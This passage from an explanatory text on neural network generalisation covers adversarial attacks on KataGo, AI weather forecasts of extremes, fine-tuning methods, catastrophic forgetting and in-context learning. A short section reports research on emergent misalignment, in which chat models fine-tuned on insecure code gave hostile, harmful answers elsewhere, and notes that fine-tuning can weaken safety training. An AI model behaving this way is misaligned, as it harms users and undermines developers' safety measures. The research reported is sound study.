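Real networks have millions of weights, so many more combinations of weights can give the same results on the test data. The weather-forecasting networks GenCast and FourCastNet 3 show how an average can hide differences. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared versions of the two trained on the same historical record. Their global scores differed by about 1%. Around tropical cyclones, GenCast's overall score was 3 to 5% better, but in forecasts of up to about six days it underestimated the strongest winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did. The two networks have different designs, so random starting values are not the only cause of these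 differences. Still, the global scores alone would give a forecaster no basis for choosing between them in a cyclone.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo was a good candidate for a system without such weaknesses because it plays far better than any human. It also learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, so throughout training it faces an opponent that is trying to win.

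The researchers trained an adversary, a second network that played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. The first successful adversary beat KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

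The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Yet amateurs easily beat the attacking program, since it plays poor Go and wins only by causing KataGo to make one enormous blunder. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

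KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network, even when KataGo was limited to 32 search steps. But Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions and tried their own defence, which alternated between training an adversary to attack KataGo and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds.

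| Defended version of KataGo | Attack trained against it | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Adjusted ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Adjusted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | A new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same with more attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
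| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |

Training the fresh adversary in the last row took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo. A human beginner who has heard about the ring attack can defend against all its variants, but KataGo learned to resist particular rings and lost to slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network design that doesn't apply the same local filters across the board, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spots never exploits them.

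The defences did make attacks harder. Attackers' win rates generally fall as KataGo searches more, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical. Most people who play KataGo will never try to build a ring, so its average strength is the relevant measure for them, but that doesn't show it can withstand an opponent who looks for a weakness.

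### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Some natural events have no precedent. An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. Physics-based models instead solve equations of atmospheric motion, which apply to record storms as well as ordinary ones.

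Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation by removing strong storms from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet. They trained copies of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015. One training set left out every moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm), which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-step scale. A control set left out the same number of moments at random but kept the strong storms.

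The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. Models trained on the full set or the control set forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Models trained without strong storms predicted pressures barely below 980 hPa, and when a forecast began with an already strong storm, they predicted it would weaken. All the versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so the problem did not show up in the usual scores.

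When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, FourCastNet did much better on Category 5 storms in the missing region than when they removed strong storms from every region. In the western Pacific, it matched the fully trained version on 3 of 13 storms. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures were in every training set but did not help, because a different physical process drives them and their winds relate differently to pressure. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can generalise across regions from events with similar dynamics.

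A storm's path is easier to predict than its strength because it depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model from China, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare tracks with sudden turns. Chalumeau and colleagues could compare forecasts for 41 storms from 2025, and found that Google's FGN predicted location better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of them. However, FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds, and the physics-based system was closer to the reference.

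### The dispute over record weather

Evidence on heat, cold and wind records is more contested. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested how well models forecast events in 2018 and 2020 that broke local monthly records set between 1979 and 2017. At nearly all forecast lengths, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had larger errors than HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The further a value went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it, almost as if their predictions had a soft cap.

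Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even the best possible forecast could show the same pattern. Suppose the record is 41 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 40 °C. It will never predict a record, and it will be two degrees too low on days that reach 42 °C, even though it has made the best use of the available information. Looking only at days that broke records therefore guarantees an underestimate. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and also checked the days on which a model forecast a record, where HRES again did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts, the temperature ranking reversed depending on which reconstruction of the weather they used to measure the errors. The AI models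 had trouble with record winds more consistently.

Newer AI systems avoid the averaging problem by producing many possible forecasts, known as an ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Let r be the old heat record, x the temperature that occurred and F(z) the forecast probability of a temperature of z or less. Their score counts errors only beyond the record:

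score = ∫ (F(z) − 1[x ≤ z])² dz, from z = r upwards

The term 1[x ≤ z] is 1 when x is at most z and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The score penalises a forecast for giving too little probability to a record that happens, and for giving probability to one that doesn't.

Two days ahead, the four AI systems scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble for record heat and 34–41% better for record cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four were also better for wind records, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29% worse two days ahead. For heat two standard deviations beyond the old record, the two-day advantage grew to 55–62%, but only 28 observations were that extreme. The ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often, so the AI systems' advantage came mainly from fewer false alarms. On those 28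 observations, the error of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 18% larger than the ensemble's.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI ensembles have a clearer advantage on heat. They missed fewer records, and weather station data supported the result. Even single-forecast AI models look better under some scores. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative about extremes in most settings, after the same statistical adjustment was applied to all the forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the scores. HRES predicts records far more often than the AI models, so it does well when only missed records count and badly when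 false alarms are heavily penalised.

These results undermine the general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond local records. They don't contradict the experiment with the missing cyclones, because a record for one place can still fall within the training distribution of a model trained on the whole globe. GraphCast, for instance, predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, and Zhang and colleagues say this may be because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. Sun's team removed all comparable tropical storms worldwide from the data, so their experiment is a stricter test of extrapolation, though it covers only one model and one kind of event.

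### When failure can be predicted

Before putting a model to use, developers can sometimes estimate how much accuracy it will lose. Once researchers had collected new pictures for ImageNet, a classifier's score on the old pictures was enough to predict its score on the new ones. The line relating the two scores predicts 68.6% for a classifier that scored 80% on the old pictures, and it is within two points of the actual scores for the three networks named above. A different set of new pictures would need its own line.

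When developers suspect a shortcut, they can calculate how well that feature alone predicts the answer, as Zech's team did with the hospital, and then report results for each site separately. This requires someone to think of the feature. For rare events, developers can search the training data for cases of the same kind and strength. If there are none in any region, the cyclone experiment suggests that the model will underestimate the event.

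A model's output gives little warning that it is wrong. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms forecast 2023's Hurricane Lee as a moderate cyclone, and its forecasts showed no sign of the error. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game against the ring attack, often until one move before it lost the ring. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this flaw before the team trained a network to search for weaknesses.

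## Retraining a network for a new task

When a network fails on a new kind of input, or when developers need it for a different task, they can train it further instead of starting again. The methods differ mainly in how much of the old network they change.

### Frozen features, full fine-tuning and LoRA

The method that takes the least computation keeps the old weights frozen. ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the ImageNet winner, turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features, just before its output layer. An engineer runs each new picture through the network once, stores the features, and trains only a new output layer on them. With five outputs, that layer has 2,048 × 5 = 10,240 weights and five constants, while the frozen part has about 23.5 million. This works only if the features contain the information needed for the new task.

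In full fine-tuning, the engineer attaches the same new layer but lets training change every weight in the network. This can improve accuracy greatly. In *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, to recognise people by their pulse. Its accuracy was 30.6% with its old weights frozen and 88.0% after full fine-tuning.

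Fine-tuning all of a big network on few examples can fit it to the quirks of those examples, so researchers often froze the old layers when data were scarce. This practice may be too cautious. In *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), fine-tuning with early stopping gave better results than freezing the old layers on a set of only 5,000 eye photographs.

The other drawback is storage, because each fine-tuned copy is as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, that means 350 gigabytes per task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a way round this. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀. Full fine-tuning changes W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW has as many numbers as W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and builds the change from two thin matrices, so the weights in use are W₀ + BA and the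 layer's output is

h = W₀x + BAx

Suppose W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the engineer chooses a rank of 8. Then A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and reduces the input to 8 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and expands those 8 numbers into 4,096 corrections. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses these same values as its example and gives the number of trained values as r(n_in + n_out). Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% of the 4,096² = 16,777,216 values in W₀. Training adjusts far fewer values, but the corrections for any input must together form a weighted sum of B's eight columns.

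B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the engineer can add BA to W₀ and run the network at its original speed. To switch tasks, the engineer can subtract BA and add the matrices for another task. Hu and colleagues reduced the file for a GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the layers' matrices. A hundred adapted versions take up about 354 gigabytes in total instead of 35 terabytes, though running any of them still requires the whole 350-gigabyte model.

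Training far fewer parameters did not reduce accuracy. RoBERTa, a smaller language model, averaged 87.2 on eight language tasks with 0.3 million trained parameters, against 86.4 when all 125 million were trained. Hu and colleagues took the second figure from earlier publications, so the small lead means little. They suspected that the change a network needs for a new task is much simpler than the network itself, and for GPT-3 a change of rank one or two could be enough.

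### Which layers carry over

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how general each layer of an ImageNet classifier is. They split the 1,000 categories at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top, and trained those on B. The network trained only on B classified 62.5% of photographs correctly. If the new network does as well, the copied layers are general enough for B.

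Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Layer 1 detects edges and patches of colour, which networks trained on photographs nearly always learn to do. Copying three layers lowered accuracy slightly, while copying four to seven caused a clear drop.

The higher layers' specialisation for A's categories explained only part of the loss in accuracy. In a control experiment, the researchers also copied layers from network B, froze them, and retrained the rest on B itself, so the task was unchanged. Accuracy still fell with three to six copied layers, and fell most with four or five. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and retraining the upper layers did not restore that fit. This caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

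When the researchers let the copied layers train as well, the loss in performance disappeared. The networks that started from A beat the network trained only on B by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when they kept at least five layers. Longer training does not explain the gain, since networks that started from B and trained for just as long gained almost nothing. Training on A first helped even though B had plenty of photographs of its own.

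Features carried over less well when the researchers put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other. Both halves were still ordinary photographs, which are much more like each other than like an X-ray.

### ImageNet pretraining for medical images

By 2019 ImageNet pretraining was the standard starting point for medical classifiers, including the pneumonia networks that Zech's team tested. To examine whether it helps, Raghu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to recognise diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. In a third version, they drew each layer's weights at random with the same average and spread as the pretrained weights, which preserved the scale of the weights but destroyed every learned feature.

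| Retinal photographs used for training | AUC, random start | AUC, random start with pretrained scale | AUC, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | | 0.946 |
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| All, about 250,000 | 0.964 | | 0.967 |

Pretraining helped noticeably with 5,000 or 10,000 photographs and hardly at all with 100,000. At 10,000, copying only the scale of the pretrained weights produced 0.011 of the 0.015 gain. Much of what looked like reuse of visual knowledge therefore came from starting the training with weights of a suitable size.

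Pretraining also helped because it compensated for ResNet-50 being too large for the data. When trained from random weights on 5,000 photographs, a simpler network a third of the size scored 0.936, compared with 0.922 for ResNet-50. Pretraining raised the simpler network's score only to 0.939. On the full set, a network with about one million weights scored 0.958, although it was much worse than ResNet-50 at ImageNet.

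Pretraining also sped up training, partly because of the features the network had learned, but only those in the lowest couple of layers. Raghu and colleagues got equal results when they replaced the pretrained first layer with edge detectors defined by formulas. This agrees with the layer-by-layer experiment on photographs. On chest X-rays, pretraining improved accuracy for some diseases and slightly lowered it for others. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) still describes the results of such transfer in medicine as inconsistent, especially for grey-scale images.

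### How much data pretraining saves

For language models, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained some models only on programs in the Python language, and others on English text first and Python afterwards. For each pretrained model they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, without pretraining, to reach the same loss. They call this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it follows

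D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of Python characters in the fine-tuning set and N is the number of weights. For text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, so pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by roughly 475. The measured curve for this example gives a multiplier closer to 1,000, so the formula is only good for the order of magnitude. With ten times as much Python, the formula's multiplier falls to about 72, because D_T grows much more slowly than D_F. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python.

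A smaller α means that the two kinds of data are more similar. When Hernandez and colleagues mixed other programming languages into the pretraining text, α fell to 0.096 and k rose to 210,000, while β stayed the same. A model pretrained this way therefore gains more when Python is scarce, but its advantage runs out sooner as Python becomes plentiful.

The formula applies while fine-tuning data are scarce, which the researchers define as less than a tenth of what a model of that size could use. They tested only one target, Python, and did not tune the training settings for small datasets. It would be unwise to reuse their constants for X-rays, but the retinal results show the same pattern, in which the benefit is large with few examples and shrinks as more are added.

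### A head start on pulse signals

Kataria and colleagues found a case in which pretraining sped up learning without supplying any useful features. They used MOMENT, a general model that had learned from many kinds of data series, such as weather, traffic and electricity use. They trained it on 9.6 million 30-second recordings of photoplethysmography, the optical pulse signal that smartwatches record, starting once from its saved weights and once from random weights.

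After 2,000 training steps, the version that began from the checkpoint was ahead on about 12 of 15 tasks in which a model estimates a quantity such as heart rate, with a median improvement of 4.6%. Before the pulse training, however, MOMENT's features were no better for these tasks than those of the same network with random weights. The median difference in R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was 0.005, small enough to be due to chance. The checkpoint therefore helped the network learn about pulses, even though its features gave no advantage beforehand. Chronos-2, the other general model in the experiment, already had useful features and was ahead from the start.

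Chronos-2 lost its lead after about 3 million recordings, and MOMENT lost nearly all of its lead after about 12 million, counting repeats, which is a quarter of the training it received.

A model can score well even when its learned features are worthless, so the problem is easy to miss. With its weights frozen, MOMENT had the best average of four model families on classification tasks, but a test of an untrained copy showed that pretraining was not the reason. Without that test, most people would have credited the pretraining.

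### Aurora

*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports much more success with Aurora, a Microsoft Research model with 1.3 billion weights. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI weather models over South Asia, Aurora learned from many datasets, including reconstructions of past weather, operational forecasts and climate simulations. Its developers then fine-tuned it to forecast air quality, ocean waves, the tracks of tropical cyclones, and weather at high resolution. They report that it outperformed several specialised forecasting systems already in operation, using a fraction of the computation.

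Each adaptation of Aurora took a small team of engineers four to eight weeks, including data preparation. Conventional models of the same phenomena typically take years to develop. This comparison overstates Aurora's advantage because it leaves out the time spent on pretraining, but a team that starts from the finished model doesn't have to repeat that step.

Other researchers have since also repurposed Aurora. *FlowDA* (2026) adapts it to data assimilation, which combines scattered observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. In one version, the researchers trained Aurora's input and output stages and added LoRA matrices of rank 60 in between, training 37 million parameters in total, under 3% of the model's size.

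Aurora's new tasks were close to its old one, because waves and air pollution depend on winds, which it could already forecast. The electricity use and heartbeat data used with MOMENT have little to do with each other. This difference is probably the main reason Aurora gained so much more from its pretraining than MOMENT did.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs because training on a new task, B, changes the weights that an earlier task, A, depended on. Mixing examples of both tasks prevents this, but then developers have to keep data from every earlier task and train on it again. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, looked for a method that needs no old examples. A large network has many combinations of weights that perform B equally well, and some of them should be close to the combination that performed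 A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, searches for one of those by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss_B + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − a_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, a_i is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. F_i, a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, estimates how steeply the loss on A rises when that weight moves. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back towards a_i, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 1.0 to the loss if F_i is 50, but only 0.01 if F_i is 0.5.

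Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of every picture according to a new fixed rule. With ordinary training, performance on the first task fell steeply as soon as the second began. Holding every weight equally close to its old value protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second task and retained the first, and its error rose only modestly over a long series of further shuffles. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed in a replication, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, that the method greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

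The harder test required a version of DQN to learn ten Atari games in one network. Each game earned up to 1 point, with the full point given for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the network never managed more than one game at a time. With the penalty, it learned several. It also had help from a separate memory of recent play for each game, a small number of weights reserved for each game, and a module that recognised which game was on the screen.

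### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Two research teams found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They made dozens of versions with different settings and checked each on six tests of older abilities, such as common sense and programming. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the new task and left the older scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost older abilities, most sharply when the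 new task was mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

The explanation they offer is that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from its original ones. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer y the probability p₀(y), and the retrained one gives it p(y), then

KL = Σ p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

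Suppose a network has to name any even digit when it sees a picture of an even number. For one picture, it originally gives "2" a probability of 0.6, "4" 0.2 and "7" 0.2. Reinforcement learning that rewards both even answers might change these probabilities to 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. Supervised training with the label "4" might change them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both retrained networks are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence between the original and new probabilities is 0.43 for the first and 2.74 for the second, because the second has almost stopped answering "2", which is also correct.

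Shenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a small network that could also classify pictures of clothing, and measured how much of that skill it lost. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. They also calculated the set of correct labels that would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on the choice of answers rather than the algorithm itself.

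In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with models from the Llama and Qwen families. They suspected that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model trains on answers it would currently give. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written beforehand still caused considerable forgetting. Forgetting fell substantially when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers at every step. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but supervised training then scored lower on the new task, even with more passes.

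The language models in both studies had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems, and nearly all the tasks had answers that a program could check. Each model learned only one new task, so the results give little evidence about a model that goes on learning for years.

### Learning during use

Shenfeld and colleagues describe today's models as largely "static" once they are in use. A chatbot can use new information in its prompt, but its lack of lasting memory counts as a serious gap in tests of general intelligence.

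Updating the weights during use would bring back the problem Kirkpatrick's team described in 2016. Tasks arrive without labels, change without warning, and may not return for a long time. The remedies above each need something that is often missing. Elastic weight consolidation needs to know when a task has ended so that it can protect the weights that task relied on, which is why the Atari network had a module to recognise the game. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and most conversations don't come with a right answer. A company could still collect conversations and retrain the model every few months, but that would be more fine-tuning rather than learning during use.

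### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the new task. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that chat models fine-tuned to write code with security holes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from forgetting because the model acquires a new tendency and applies it far outside the fine-tuning examples.

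The effect is strong on some questions and weak on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons in the training process, the original model and the data. The harmful model might be just one of several that fit the examples equally well, as in underspecification, in which case a different training schedule could lead to a harmless one. The researchers tried various schedules on one dataset and found no convincing case in which the model fitted the examples as well and behaved better.

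They had more success predicting how badly the fine-tuned model would answer a test question, which they could partly do from the original model's internal activity on that question before any fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions. It seems that the network doesn't store "how to write code for this customer" separately, and that adjusting it for that task also affects its other answers. The predictions might help developers decide which questions to test first, although the researchers describe some of these signals as only potential.

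Ordinary fine-tuning can do less dramatic harm. Earlier work had shown that it often weakens a model's safety training, so Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting. A developer who measures only performance on the new task will notice neither problem.

### When repurposing is cheap, useless or harmful

Repurposing takes the fewest resources when a suitable model already exists, its old task is close to the new one, and examples of the new task are scarce. Kataria and colleagues found a quick way to estimate the benefit. They froze the general model and scored it on each task after fitting a simple output layer. Tasks with higher scores also tended to gain more, early in training, from starting with the general model's weights, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 for both models. Repeating the test with an untrained copy shows whether the learned features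 contribute to the scores.

Pretraining adds little accuracy when there are plenty of examples, as the retinal photographs showed. When examples are few, it helps only up to a limit. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) calls the most that pretraining could contribute with unlimited data the "transfer gap". Beyond that limit, only more examples of the new task help. Sometimes the input doesn't contain the answer. In the controlled pulse experiment, no model extracted any signal on 30 of 45 numerical tasks, such as estimating blood chemistry. For several laboratory values in stable patients, repeating the last measured value was more accurate than any of the networks.

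Pretraining can make the final model worse. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in small models fine-tuned on very large datasets. Once there were more than about 100 million characters of Python to train on, a model with one million weights did better starting from random weights than from pretraining on text, and further training didn't close the gap. They call this ossification because pretraining seems to leave the weights less able to adapt. They did not test whether better training settings would fix it, and thought large models might behave differently.

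The side effects matter more when the model still has other tasks to do. A clinic that uses a network only for retinal photographs doesn't need it to recognise albatrosses any more, but a company that fine-tunes its chatbot to write code still needs it to answer customers well. If the company used LoRA and kept the added matrices separate, it can restore the original model exactly by removing them. After full fine-tuning, it needs a saved copy of the old weights.

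## Models that take a new task from a prompt, from 2020

Since 2020, users have been able to give some networks a new task without retraining them, by describing the task or giving a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 did this for text in 2020, and its CLIP did it for image classification in 2021. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used a single network to handle text and images, play games and control a robot arm, though it still needed fine-tuning for new tasks. Current models far outperform all three.

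### Why one kind of training covers many tasks

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token in ordinary text, with the same loss as the ImageNet classifier but a vocabulary of tokens instead of 1,000 categories. Lowering that loss takes different skills in different documents. Completing "The French word for cheese is" requires translation, and predicting the last line of a film review requires judging the review's tone. Nobody has to label these tasks or even know that the text contains them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, points out that a single text sometimes repeats one task many times, as a page of sums does. The network therefore also practises continuing a pattern from earlier items.

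CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with their captions, taken from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, and the network had to match each picture to its caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compare each step to a new, randomly created classification task with 32,768 categories and one example of each. An ImageNet classifier trains on the same 1,000 categories throughout.

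### In-context learning, step by step

Suppose a user types "cheese → fromage, bread → pain, milk →". The software splits this into tokens. Each layer of the network then updates its numbers for every token using the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. At the last arrow, the output layer gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. If the network has detected the pattern, "lait" gets the highest probability. The software adds that word to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. If the user types "cheese → CHEESE, bread → BREAD, milk →" instead, the same weights produce "MILK".

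Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning when the prompt contains several examples, one-shot learning when it contains one, and zero-shot learning when it contains only an instruction. In all three cases, nothing learned from one prompt carries over to the next. Few-shot prompts for GPT-3 typically contained 10 to 100 examples, within a limit of 2,048 tokens.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Researchers have since proposed several explanations of what happens inside the model, and more than one may be right.

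Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2021 that the network in effect infers what kind of text it is continuing. Each example makes some tasks more plausible and others less:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

In the first prompt above, "fromage" is very likely if the task is translation into French and very unlikely if it is capitalisation. On this account, the examples mostly select a skill the network already has, and common tasks have an advantage because their P(task) is higher.

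Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a more specific mechanism in 2022. Parts of the network called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "Krizhevsky" followed "Alex" earlier in a text, it becomes more likely after the next "Alex". Some of these heads also match similar items. The evidence is strong for small networks and more indirect for large ones.

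A third account holds that attention can carry out a step of training within a single pass through the network. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed this in 2022 for simple numerical tasks. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to find w such that y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of ordinary training on the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then

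ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this, because it compares x with each earlier xᵢ and adds up the yᵢ, each weighted by how closely its xᵢ matches x. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.2, the result is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. This proves that attention can learn from examples in a prompt, but not that a large language model translates "milk" this way.

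### GPT-3 against fine-tuned models

GPT-3 had over 100 times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning it for any of them. GPT-2 had shown only a weak ability to do tasks this way. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, more than 35 points behind the best system. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples in the prompt, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Its highest score was still at least five points below the best system's.

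On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with several. The higher score equalled or beat those of the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-3 outperformed specially trained models on some tasks but not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD2, two standard tests of language understanding. GPT-3 also did poorly at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading-comprehension tests.

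GPT-3's training data included much of the internet, so it may have included some test questions. Brown and colleagues found little effect on most datasets but marked a few scores as possibly inflated. They also made up tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text, such as removing random symbols from a word. GPT-3 improved at this as the prompt got more examples, and larger versions improved faster. GPT-3 could also use an invented word, like Marcus's "schmister", after seeing one definition.

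### CLIP as a classifier made from words

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for a picture and its own caption and dissimilar for the other pairs. To build a classifier, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a seagull." CLIP computes the similarity sₖ between the picture and each caption k, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

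pₖ = exp(c · sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(c · sⱼ)

CLIP learns the constant c in training, and it can be as high as 100. When c is 100, a similarity of 0.30 for the seagull and 0.26 for the albatross makes the seagull about 55 times as probable as the albatross, since exp(100 × (0.30 − 0.26)) = exp(4) ≈ 55.

CLIP's accuracy depends on how the prompt is worded. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, so the word "crane" alone is ambiguous. Writing "A photo of a" before each category name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different wordings added another 3.5.

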